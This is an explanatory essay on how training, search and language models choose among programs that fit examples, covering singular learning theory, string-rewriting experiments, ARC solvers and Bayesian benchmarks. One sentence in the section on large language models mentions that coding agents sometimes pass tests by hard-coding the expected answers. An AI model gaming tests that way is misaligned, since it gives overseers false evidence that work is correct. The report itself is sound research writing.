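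The claim that training approximates a search for the shortest program is therefore too strong. The evidence better fits the more limited claim that training tends to find programs it can assemble in stages that each reduce the loss. Among these programs, it may well favour simple ones. This would explain why intermediate steps make parity so much easier for transformers to learn, but the claim still lacks a precise measure of simplicity.

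### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, offers such a measure. It replaces the length of a description with the number of nearby weight settings that work almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose average loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ,

sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The smaller it is, the more slowly the volume shrinks, and the simpler the solution is by this measure.

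| Extra loss near the solution | Volume is proportional to | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In simple statistical models, the coefficient is half the number of weights that affect the output. It can be lower in neural networks, because changing some weights has very little effect near a solution, as in the last row of the table.

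The coefficient matters for a Bayesian learner, which keeps every weight setting and weights each one by how well it explains the examples. After *n* examples, the cost of the region around a solution is approximately

n × average loss + λ ln n.

This resembles a two-part description length, and the region with the lowest total has the most weight. Suppose two solutions fit equally well, with coefficients of 10 and 12. After 1,000 examples, the region around the simpler solution has about 1,000² = 1,000,000 times the weight of the other. If the more complex solution instead has a loss lower by 0.01 per example, its region has the greater weight after about 1,460 examples.

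Two programs of the same length can have different learning coefficients. If a computer sometimes misreads symbols of its program, a symbol that must be read correctly every time contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. A symbol contributes at most 1/3 if the program still gives the right answer after one misreading of it, and at most 1/(s + 2) if the program still gives the right answer after *s* misreadings.

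A program can gain this protection by repeating a calculation three times and taking a majority vote. Suppose this adds 20 symbols to a 100-symbol program and protects the original 100 against one misreading. If the contributions simply add up, the coefficient falls from 50 to at most about 43, so a Bayesian learner could favour the new program even though it is longer and slower.

This measure is closer than weight norm to the random-weight experiments in the previous section, where functions were common if many weight settings produced them. But it has a similar limitation. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, and nobody has established how far it applies to gradient descent. The coefficient also depends on which inputs the learner sees, so it isn't a fixed property of a program.

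With few examples, the constant in front of ε^λ can matter more than the learning coefficient λ. Extra losses of w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, but the region around the second solution is only a tenth as wide. Parity's solutions in transformers are unusually sharp in this sense, which λ alone does not capture. After six examples, ln n is only about 1.8, so λ does not reliably predict whether a network will learn first bit or parity.

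## What do program search and trained models do with the same examples?

Du worked out which short programs fitted a set of examples, then gave the same examples to a program search and to small language models. Each program applies one to five replacement rules, in order, to a string of letters. For example, the rule ex→azw replaces every "ex" with "azw". The left side of a rule has one to three letters and the right side has at most three. With an alphabet of 17 letters, there are about 27 million one-rule programs and more than 10¹⁴ two-rule programs.

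### A shortcut and the example that removes it

In one of Du's tasks, the intended program replaces "ex" with "azw", then "wa" with "y". It turns "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then into "dzazy". The other four base examples, "yf", "gud", "czua" and "bwcied", contain neither "ex" nor "wa", so the program leaves them unchanged. A single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" also fits all five examples.

We can check by hand that no other single rule fits. No letter appears twice in "dzexa", so a rule can act on it in only one place. The input ends in "a" and the output ends in "y", so the rule must replace the end of the string. The two strings first differ at the third letter, so the replacement must start there or earlier. The three-letter limit rules out an earlier start, so the rule must be exa→azy.

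Du ran an exhaustive version of this check on every task. Since at least one example changes, the left side of any rule that fits must appear in one of the inputs, and the right side must appear in one of the outputs unless it is empty. In this case each side has 38 possibilities, so the check covers 1,444 rules instead of 27 million.

The two programs agree on some further strings and disagree on others.

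| Input | Intended program | exa→azy |
|---|---|---|
| iiiexa | iiiazy | iiiazy |
| hhexa | hhazy | hhazy |
| wbawex | wbayzw | wbawex |
| azwex | azyzw | azwex |

Du made two versions of the task, each with six examples. The ambiguous version adds iiiexa→iiiazy to the base examples, so the shortcut still fits. The two-rule version adds wbawex→wbayzw instead, and no single rule fits. Both added examples are six letters long and change only the last three, so the tasks look much alike. Du kept the other two strings, "hhexa" and "azwex", as a hidden test.

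An example can rule out a shortcut even if its output is the same as its input. In another task, the intended program is f→fdd, then db→c. It turns "fb" into "fddb" and then "fdc", and the single rule b→dc gives the same result. One of the original examples was "iyxbdc", which the intended program leaves unchanged. When Du removed this example, b→dc fitted all the remaining ones. With it included, b→dc fails because it turns "iyxbdc" into "iyxdcdc".

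Shortcuts like these also arise by accident. Du checked an archive of 1,008 tasks whose intended programs have two to five rules, and found that a single rule fit all the examples in 23 of them. In one of these tasks, the intended program replaces v with zi, then z with zv, then z with b. The rule v→bvi fits all five examples but leaves "z" unchanged, where the intended program gives "bv". A solver can therefore score well on such a task without the multi-step inference that the task is supposed to measure.

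### What the search and the models returned

Du built 120 pairs of tasks like the first one. The search tried all one-rule programs, then moved on to two-rule programs, and stopped after ten seconds of processor time. The language models could write up to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), including their reasoning. In the table, "solved" means the returned program fitted all six examples, and each number is out of 120.

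| Solver | Ambiguous: solved | Ambiguous: passed hidden test | Two-rule: solved | Two-rule: passed hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | 120 | 0 | 95 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The search could not pass the hidden test in the ambiguous version, because it always returns a one-rule program if one fits the examples, and each hidden pair includes a string, such as "azwex", that every such program gets wrong. With one example changed, the same search, still preferring short programs, passed 87 hidden tests. It ran out of time on the 25 two-rule tasks it did not solve.

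The language models mostly followed the shortcut as well. On 60 of the 67 ambiguous tasks that Qwen3-8B solved, its program was right on both strings that the shortcut gets right and wrong on both strings that the shortcut gets wrong. The same was true for 49 of Olmo's 52. But the models did not always return the shortest program. Only 45 of Qwen's 67 programs had a single rule, so at least 15 of the 60 were longer than necessary and still gave the shortcut's answers.

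Much of Qwen's drop from 67 solved tasks to 12 came from running out of tokens. It reached the limit on 101 of the two-rule tasks, compared with 43 of the ambiguous ones. Doubling the limit from 4,096 tokens to 8,192 raised its two-rule successes from 2 to 12, so a higher limit would probably raise them further. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model can't infer two rules.

Du also ran the returned programs on two larger sets of new strings. The first set was drawn at random, and the intended programs leave 87% of its strings unchanged. The search's one-rule programs agreed with the intended ones on 87% of this set, about the same as a program that does nothing. In the second set, both intended rules change every string, and the one-rule programs were right on only 0.4%.

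The search's two-rule programs did much better on the second set but were still right only about half the time. Two rules can also be a shortcut. In the first task, exa→azy followed by wex→yzw gives the correct output for all nine strings mentioned above but leaves "ex" unchanged, where the intended program gives "azw". The language models' programs were right on all nine strings of a task 21 times, but their rules were never the intended ones.

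These results come from small models and a very restricted language. Du selected the 120 pairs from 15,004 candidates and took only one answer from each model per task. The search also had an advantage because it was written for this language. Changing the example removes the one-rule solutions and gives the solver more information, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The pattern also held when Du varied the number of shared examples from three to six, although nearly all the examples that varied were strings the intended program leaves unchanged.

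### Writing a program or predicting the grid

In Du's experiment, the search and the language models both wrote explicit programs. Li and colleagues used the ARC grid puzzles to compare this approach, called induction, with transduction, in which a model predicts the output directly. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write Python programs and another to produce output grids. In the main comparison, both copies learned from the same artificial puzzles, which a language model had made by recombining 100 hand-written solutions.

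The two models solved similar numbers of puzzles, but each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. The difference was not just luck, because each kind of model kept solving much the same puzzles when Li and colleagues retrained it from different random starting points. They found the difference surprising because, with unlimited training data, the two approaches should converge on the same answers.

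On ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by concept, induction did better on counting, which takes a line or two of code, while transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Induction also seems better at combining several concepts, but this matters less on ConceptARC because each puzzle uses only one.

Li and colleagues then built a larger system, BARC, using up to 400,000 artificial puzzles. They tested it on ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Induction sampled 20,000 programs per puzzle, took a majority vote among those that fitted the examples, and solved 38%. Transduction solved 29%, or 43% with two additions. Together they solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%.

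The first addition was test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights on the new puzzles before it answers. It treats each demonstration in turn as the test, so it needs no hidden answers. The second addition was to have the network answer several times with the colours swapped or the grid flipped across its diagonal, undo the change each time, and prefer the most common answer. This gives transduction a partial substitute for running a program on the examples, because a correct answer should not depend on which colours the puzzle uses.

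Induction depends heavily on how many programs it can try. In a version of BARC that used less compute and sampled only a few hundred programs per puzzle, induction solved 14% of the public puzzles and transduction solved 32%. On the private test set, they solved 4% and 18%. Induction was also more sensitive than transduction to the quality of the training puzzles. In an earlier experiment, having a stronger model write the puzzle descriptions raised induction's score from 11% to 19% and transduction's from 13.5% to 15%.

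### A network that learns from one puzzle

BARC draws on a large pretrained model and hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles. CompressARC, the system in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), instead starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for a short description of the puzzle, leaving the missing output grid unconstrained. The method relies on the assumption that the shortest description will fill in that grid correctly.

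1. The system draws random numbers *z* from a distribution that it can adjust.
2. A network with 76,000 parameters turns *z* into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. The cost is the number of bits needed to specify *z* plus the number needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the distribution and the network's weights to reduce this cost.

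CompressARC trained for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes. With two guesses per puzzle, it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's demonstrations solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it is above, below, left or right of the centre. CompressARC was copying the lines by step 50 and colouring the side boxes correctly by step 350. At the end, only 4 of the 18 parts of *z* still held information. They encoded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

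In some repeats, however, one of the four necessary parts lost its information during training, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the correct answer. Training can therefore shorten a description too much before the network has learned to use the information in it.

The bit count leaves out the network's weights, an omission Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". Listing every cell of eight grids of the maximum size, 30 by 30, takes about 24,000 bits. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would take more than three times as much, so listing the cells would be shorter if the weights were counted. The weights can also store information that the bit count misses. In another puzzle, the part of *z* that stored individual cells lost most of its information, but the answer didn't change. Liao and Gu believe that the network had memorised that information.

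Much of CompressARC's success probably comes from its network's design, which Liao and Gu refined using ARC's training puzzles, so the success is not a clean test of the minimum description length principle. The network treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike, so *z* must use bits to encode any difference between them. It also has built-in operations for shifting a grid by one cell and for carrying information across it. The image network had neither this design nor the description-length penalty, so comparing the two networks can't show whether the design or the penalty matters more.

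### Small recursive networks

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC, and 8% in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier recursive network with 27 million parameters, scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle input and the current answer, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times.

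These networks do not receive the demonstrations when they answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that training uses the demonstrations from the test puzzles, along with many recoloured, rotated and reflected copies. For each puzzle, the network learns an embedding, which is a list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. When the network is given the test input, this embedding is its only link to the puzzle's demonstrations. The network uses the embedding rather like a program in a form people cannot read.

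*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested which parts of the system matter. A trained model did not work without its puzzle embeddings. Voting over altered copies of each puzzle raised the score substantially. The model reached most of its performance after the first recursion step. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer in a similar way, with a separate embedding for each puzzle. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so recursion is not necessary for results at this level.

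Program search without any neural network has also improved. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, an evolutionary search for programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combining it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, gave a score of 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This fits BARC's finding that the two approaches solve different puzzles.

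All these scores are now far below the best. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December 2026.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC, induction | 8 billion | 38% | – |
| BARC, transduction | 8 billion | 43% | – |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
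| AlexNot | none | – | 13.33% |
| 2025 competition winner | – | – | 24.03% |
| 2026 competition winner | – | – | 91.25% |

Some scores are for public puzzles and others for private ones, so small differences between them mean little. The smaller systems are still useful evidence because we can identify exactly which examples they learned from.

### Gradient search in a learned language

A recursive network's puzzle embedding is a single block of numbers. Macfarlane and colleagues instead trained a network to represent a program as a series of tokens from a language of its own. Their system, the Neural Language Interpreter, has one part that predicts a program from the examples and another that executes it one token at a time. Every step is differentiable, so small changes to the program change the output smoothly, and gradient descent can adjust the program until it reproduces the examples.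 The system then runs the adjusted program on the new input.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested this with three tasks on sequences of 20 symbols. In the first, the system trained on programs that shift a sequence left by one to five places, then had to infer shifts of six to ten. In the second, it trained on shifts of seven to nine places and had to infer shifts of one to three. In the third, it trained on single operations and had to infer combinations of them. The table gives accuracy on the new programs.

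| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction from the examples | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Program as one block of numbers, with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Program as tokens, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Program as tokens, with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

All four methods were perfect on new tasks of the kinds they had trained on, so an ordinary test would have shown no difference between them. Neither the token language nor the gradient search was enough alone, and the learned programs show why the combination works. The system had one token for a shift of one place and another for a shift of two, and it expressed a shift of eight by using the first token four times and the second twice.

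The approach saw only inputs and outputs, but on DeepCoder, a set of list-processing tasks, it was competitive with a method that learns from the true programs. The version that used one block of numbers was better at some kinds of generalisation on these tasks, such as handling familiar operations in a new order. The token language is still quite limited, with no "if" statements and no way to express an operation with a variable quantity, such as "add *k*". Searching it takes a lot of computation, and Macfarlane and colleagues did not test it on ARC.

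### Different kinds of error

A program that fits an ARC puzzle's demonstrations usually gives a clean grid, so when it fails, the cause is often a wrong rule. One of BARC's programs recoloured a purple shape according to its size: yellow for up to 10 cells, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange for more. The program fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test output.

CompressARC's errors are often messier. The grids it samples tend to have a few random cells in the wrong colour, even when the rest is right. Liao and Gu therefore collect answers throughout training and choose roughly the most frequent one, which works because random errors differ from one sample to the next.

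Voting is less reliable against a wrong rule, since many candidates may share it. In about half of the puzzles where some of BARC's fitting programs were wrong, a majority still gave the right output, so a vote would succeed on those puzzles but generally fail on the rest. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, generated up to 29 answers per puzzle with large language models and had another model compare the reasoning behind them. This recovered seven more correct answers than a majority vote.

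Trained networks also have trouble when a rule must run for longer. CompressARC could not count or repeat an operation many times. In one puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge of the grid to the centre, it was correct for a short distance and then guessed. A program with a loop can repeat a step as many times as needed. The Neural Language Interpreter handled longer programs, but its inputs always had 20 symbols, so the experiments don't show whether it can handle longer inputs. The clearest evidence is still the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, in which only the hand-written program worked reliably on longer strings.

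None of the ARC experiments tested wrong examples, but the methods should handle them differently. If a user of Du's language typed "dzazz" instead of "dzazy", the search, which requires an exact fit, would return exa→azz and repeat the mistake on new strings. BARC would discard every correct program and fall back on transduction. CompressARC can encode a correction for a wrong cell using a few extra bits, although its weights might memorise the error instead.

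How well a method tolerates errors in the examples depends more on how it scores a fit than on whether it uses a neural network. A version of AlexNot recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements because it balances a program's errors against its length instead of requiring an exact match.

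## Which rules do large language models infer?

Gradient descent sets a large language model's weights, as in any neural network, but training normally ends before a user gives the model examples in a prompt. The model can then predict the output for a new input directly, describe a rule in words, or write a program and, with the right tools, run it.

Writing code changes which functions are easy for a model to compute. Transformers have difficulty learning parity on long strings, for example, but a language model can write `x.bit_count()%2` and use Python to count the bits. For such a model, the architecture's biases probably matter less and its training text more.

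People wrote most of the text and code that large language models are trained on, so a model's prior should favour rules that people often state or program. This helps when the user has an ordinary rule in mind, such as extracting the year from a line of text, which is presumably a far more common request than extracting the second-smallest number. But nobody has written this prior down, so researchers have to infer it from the models' answers. Du's small models mostly followed the same shortcuts as a search for short programs, while coding agents sometimes pass tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Neither short rules nor stored answers therefore describe every case.

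### Comparing models with an exact posterior

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) built a test using a tiny programming language. Its five instructions move left or right along a tape of bits, flip the current bit, and begin or end a loop. For example, the program `[>]` moves right until it reaches a 0. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 symbols and gave shorter programs more weight. Because they limited both program length and running time, they could calculate Solomonoff's Bayesian prediction exactly for any set of examples.

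In one kind of task, the prompt showed a language model up to eight inputs with the outputs of a hidden program, and the model had to give the output for a new input. In the other, the model predicted a program's output one symbol at a time. (For the first kind, the main comparison used only programs of up to six symbols, but repeating it with the full set barely changed the results.)

Ozelim and Zenil scored each model by how closely its probabilities matched the exact ones, from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (perfect). They set 0.5 as the score of a keystroke model, in which each keystroke is 0, 1 or "end", with a probability of one third each. Under this model, any three-bit output has a probability of (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, and longer outputs are less likely.

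After eight examples, the best language models gave the right output on 92% of the tasks. But 45 of the 46 models with usable probabilities scored below 0.5, which means their probabilities were further from the exact ones than the keystroke model's were. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% of the answers right but scored 0.33. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but Ozelim and Zenil found no sign that their probabilities scored higher.

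A model can be accurate and still have a low score because accuracy depends only on its most probable answer. A model that gives the true output a probability of 0.58 will still choose it. After eight examples, the models gave the true output an average probability of 0.58, while the exact calculation gave it 0.999.

### A different prior or poor updating?

The prompt stated that one fixed program had produced the outputs, but it did not describe the language, give the length limit, or mention that short programs were more likely. A model that assumed an ordinary Python program would have good reason to give different probabilities, so the low scores do not show that the models are irrational.

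Suppose two programs, A and B, fit the examples but give different outputs for the new input. One learner's prior gives A four times the weight of B, and another learner's prior does the reverse. Both learners follow Bayes' rule, but the first gives A's output a probability of 80% and the second gives it 20%. The second learner would look badly wrong if the first were used as the standard.

The exact calculation also predicted some test outputs poorly. Ozelim and Zenil chose tasks to cover a range of lengths and difficulties, so the tasks were not typical of the prior. After two bits, for example, the calculation gave an average probability of 82% that the output would end there, but every output in that part of the test had at least three bits. On the symbol-by-symbol tasks, its average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the keystroke model. In 39 of 80 runs, a language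 model predicted the outputs better than the exact calculation did.

Disagreement about when an output ends accounted for 89% of the difference on these tasks. When Ozelim and Zenil compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, the differences were much smaller, but 69 of the 80 runs were still further from the exact probabilities than the keystroke model was.

A different prior is therefore enough to explain a low score, but the models may also update badly as examples arrive. Across 98 runs, an additional example turned a model's wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. For the exact calculation, these changes happened 406 and 46 times, and it had corrected all 46 errors by the last example.

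Even an ideal Bayesian learner can switch from a right answer to a wrong one in this way. Suppose the intended rule has probability 10% and predicts 1, a second rule has 50% and also predicts 1, and a third has 40% and predicts 0. The learner answers 1, which is correct. If the next example rules out the second rule, the intended rule rises to 20%, but the third rises to 80%, so the learner switches to 0.

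An unusual prior could therefore explain some of the reversals, but other results suggest that the models often relied on surface patterns. By the eighth example, 70% of the wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the prompt. Each task also had a second version with all the 0s and 1s swapped. A model that had found a general rule should usually have swapped its answer too, but the median model did so only 52% of the time. This doesn't prove poor updating either, because a prior may treat 0 and 1 differently.

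A better test would describe the language and the prior in the prompt, then check whether the models' probabilities moved towards the exact ones. Ozelim and Zenil propose this experiment but have not run it. They reworded the instructions for five models, which changed the scores by at most 0.041, but none of the new wordings fully described the language.

### Do models choose the simplest explanation?

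Sun and Saparov (2025) tested the preference for simplicity more directly in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, using explanations in ordinary language. They invented the categories so that the models could not rely on real-world knowledge. In one question, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, and Angela is a gomper. All three are "rainy", and the model has to propose hypotheses that explain this.

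The simplest answer is that every gomper is rainy, a single hypothesis that explains three observations. A model could also answer that every sorple is rainy and that Angela is rainy, which explains the same observations with two hypotheses. Sun and Saparov score an answer by counting how many times its hypotheses help to explain an observation, taking the average per hypothesis, and dividing by the average for the simplest answer. In the second answer, one hypothesis explains two observations and the other explains one, for an average of 1.5, so the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

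On the easiest questions, with one level of categories and one hypothesis to find, every model in the main comparison found the simplest answer more than 80% of the time. On questions with four levels of categories and several hypotheses, the models explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but rarely in the simplest way.

GPT-5.4 and o3, which were trained to reason step by step, did better. They often explained nearly everything when there were few levels, but they found the simplest explanation less often, and this gap grew as Sun and Saparov added levels. Eight worked examples with the same number of levels helped models on the harder questions, while eight easier examples did not make a significant difference.

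Some of the models' answers included unnecessary hypotheses, such as "every dropant is rainy" alongside "every gomper is rainy". Others repeated an observation as its own explanation, much like storing an example in a lookup table. Models also reversed relationships between categories, a mistake unrelated to simplicity. For instance, they proposed that all mammals are cats when the answer was that all cats are mammals.

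The results may understate the models' ability to find simple explanations, because the sample prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations but not for as few hypotheses as possible. There is also no human score for comparison, because Sun and Saparov did not ask people to produce their own explanations. They did have three people choose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions, and the majority choice matched the scoring method 79% of the time.

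The simplest hypothesis, "every gomper is rainy", is also the broadest. It covers gompers of every kind, although the only examples are two sorples and Angela. It is the intended answer because Sun and Saparov generated the observations from it. In the real world, a person with only these three examples might reasonably want more evidence.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A rule that is simple for a model may not be simple for a person, even if both favour simple rules. In the ConceptARC puzzles, models usually receive each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, while people see a picture. Sorting the colours by number is easy for a model given digits, but it would hardly occur to someone looking at coloured squares.

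Beger and colleagues found signs of this difference in the rules that models and people wrote. People more often used words for objects, such as "shape" and "line", while models more often used words for parts of the grid, such as "row", "cell" and "value". This analysis is preliminary because the researchers chose the word lists after looking at the rules.

When o3 was given the puzzles as text and could run Python code, it produced the correct grid on 75.6% of them, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.

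The human figure is uncertain because it comes from an earlier study that collected rules only for correct answers, and Beger and colleagues could not classify 19% of those rules. If all the unclassified rules were unintended, the figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could still be considerably smaller than 20 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

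A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the grid. Beger and colleagues compared the two and found that the grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. But the rules varied between attempts. When they gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any particular puzzle.

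To see whether models depend on the digits themselves, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which leaves the puzzles unchanged. They ran this test on GPT-5.2 with the two main ARC collections, not ConceptARC. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC puzzles has made the model too dependent on the usual digits. The drop fits that explanation, but symbols may also be harder for a language model to read, and unlike digits, they have no natural order to help it keep track of ten colours. Trying several sets of symbols, or shuffling the digits, would help separate these causes.

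### Rules that do not fit the examples

Wrong answers also give clues about the rule a solver used. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that reproduce the mistakes of people and language models on ARC-AGI-1. They started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model propose small edits that might explain a particular wrong grid. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced exactly that grid. They found a matching program for 49% of the 7,402 wrong human attempts in their data.

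In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the other shapes blue. A common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

Of the human errors that programs reproduced, about 77% matched programs that fitted none of the examples, and 20.9% matched programs that fitted only some. Only 1.7% matched programs that fitted every example but gave the wrong output on the test grid. A search that requires an exact fit would therefore have rejected the programs that reproduced nearly all of these errors.

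This suggests that ambiguous examples cause few of people's mistakes on ARC. But the method starts from the correct program and changes only a few lines, so it may miss an unrelated rule that also fits the examples. It also left about half of the errors unexplained. LeGris and colleagues studied only wrong answers, so the 1.7% excludes unintended rules that happen to give the right grid. Such rules made up most of what Beger and colleagues counted.

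The rules behind the errors also tended to be too simple. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the edited programs were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones on average. Some of this difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it. LeGris and colleagues therefore used the same procedure to reproduce correct answers, and those programs were only 5.2% shorter.

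People may also stop checking too soon. Of the rules that fitted only some of the examples in these puzzles, 41% fitted the first example or first few, while 17% fitted the last example or last few. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often accept a rule once it seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing.

They found a similar pattern in two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The last column below shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those for correct answers, on 56 puzzles that people and all the model versions sometimes got wrong.

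| Model | Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the same weights, and therefore the same prior from training, at every effort level. Only the length of its reasoning before it answers changes. Some oversimplification must therefore come from too little searching or checking rather than from a fixed preference for simple rules.

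Better models' errors also came from rules that fitted the examples more closely. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, 20.2% of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted some examples and 3.0% from rules that fitted all of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. As models get better at rejecting rules that contradict the examples, ambiguity may account for more of the remaining errors.

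People and models still differed in which puzzles they found hard. Difficulty for people correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models, at between 0.30 and 0.34. The models also added arithmetic in 10–16% of their wrong rules, compared with about 5% for people.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Newer systems have largely solved the ARC puzzles, if judged, as is usual, by whether their outputs are correct. The system that won the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. It ran offline on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, so it could not have found the answers online.

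The current version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the example grids with small games that have no instructions, so the solver has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its earlier reasoning. The first row below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, and the others come from Faisal.

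| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra did much of this by writing explicit rules. ARC Prize reports that it described how the games worked in logical statements and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A player who acts on a wrong rule will often see it fail, so these scores are better evidence of a usable rule than a single correct grid.

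High scores on the older puzzles are harder to interpret. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that models had overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though the official test puzzles are private. The private puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained on a lot of ARC material can do well on them without memorising any answers. As evidence, they quote reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC normally uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this familiarity raised the scores, or tell whether developers had intended it.

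This kind of familiarity acts as a prior suited to ARC. It makes the model better at guessing which rule the designer of a new ARC puzzle intended, much as DreamCoder's library helps with tasks like those it has already solved. It may help much less with puzzles from a different source, or with the same puzzles in unfamiliar symbols.

It is unknown whether the newest models still infer different rules from people. Beger and colleagues rated the rules given by o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newest model in their symbol test was GPT-5.2. The newest model Sun and Saparov tested was GPT-5.4, which still found valid explanations more often than it found the simplest ones. LeGris and colleagues tested only two open-weight models.

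Ozelim and Zenil's results show one sign of improvement. When they counted only answers given after at least five examples, GPT-5.6 and several other recent models scored above 0.5 on the input-output tasks, although the average model still scored below 0.5. None of these studies included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

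## What further evidence settles which program is meant?

One more example can settle the choice between first bit and parity, but only if the two rules disagree on it. Researchers call an input a distinguishing input if the remaining programs disagree on it. In the six-string case, 0100 is one, but 0110 is not, because both rules give 0. Similarly, in the column of bibliographic fragments, adding rows without page numbers will never separate "first number" from "last number".

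Users can rarely pick a distinguishing input because they don't know which programs the system is considering. The system can find one by running its candidates on new inputs and looking for one where their outputs differ. In an illustration for *Programming Not Only by Example*, a user turns "John Smith" into "J.S." and "Alice Bob" into "A.B.". On "Mary Jane Watson", a program that takes the first letter of every word gives "M.J.W.", one that uses only the first and last words gives "M.W.", and one that uses only the first two gives "M.J.". The user only has to recognise the right answer. If the user chooses "M.J.W.", a program that skips words without a capital still fits too, so the system might ask about "Ludwig van Beethoven" next.

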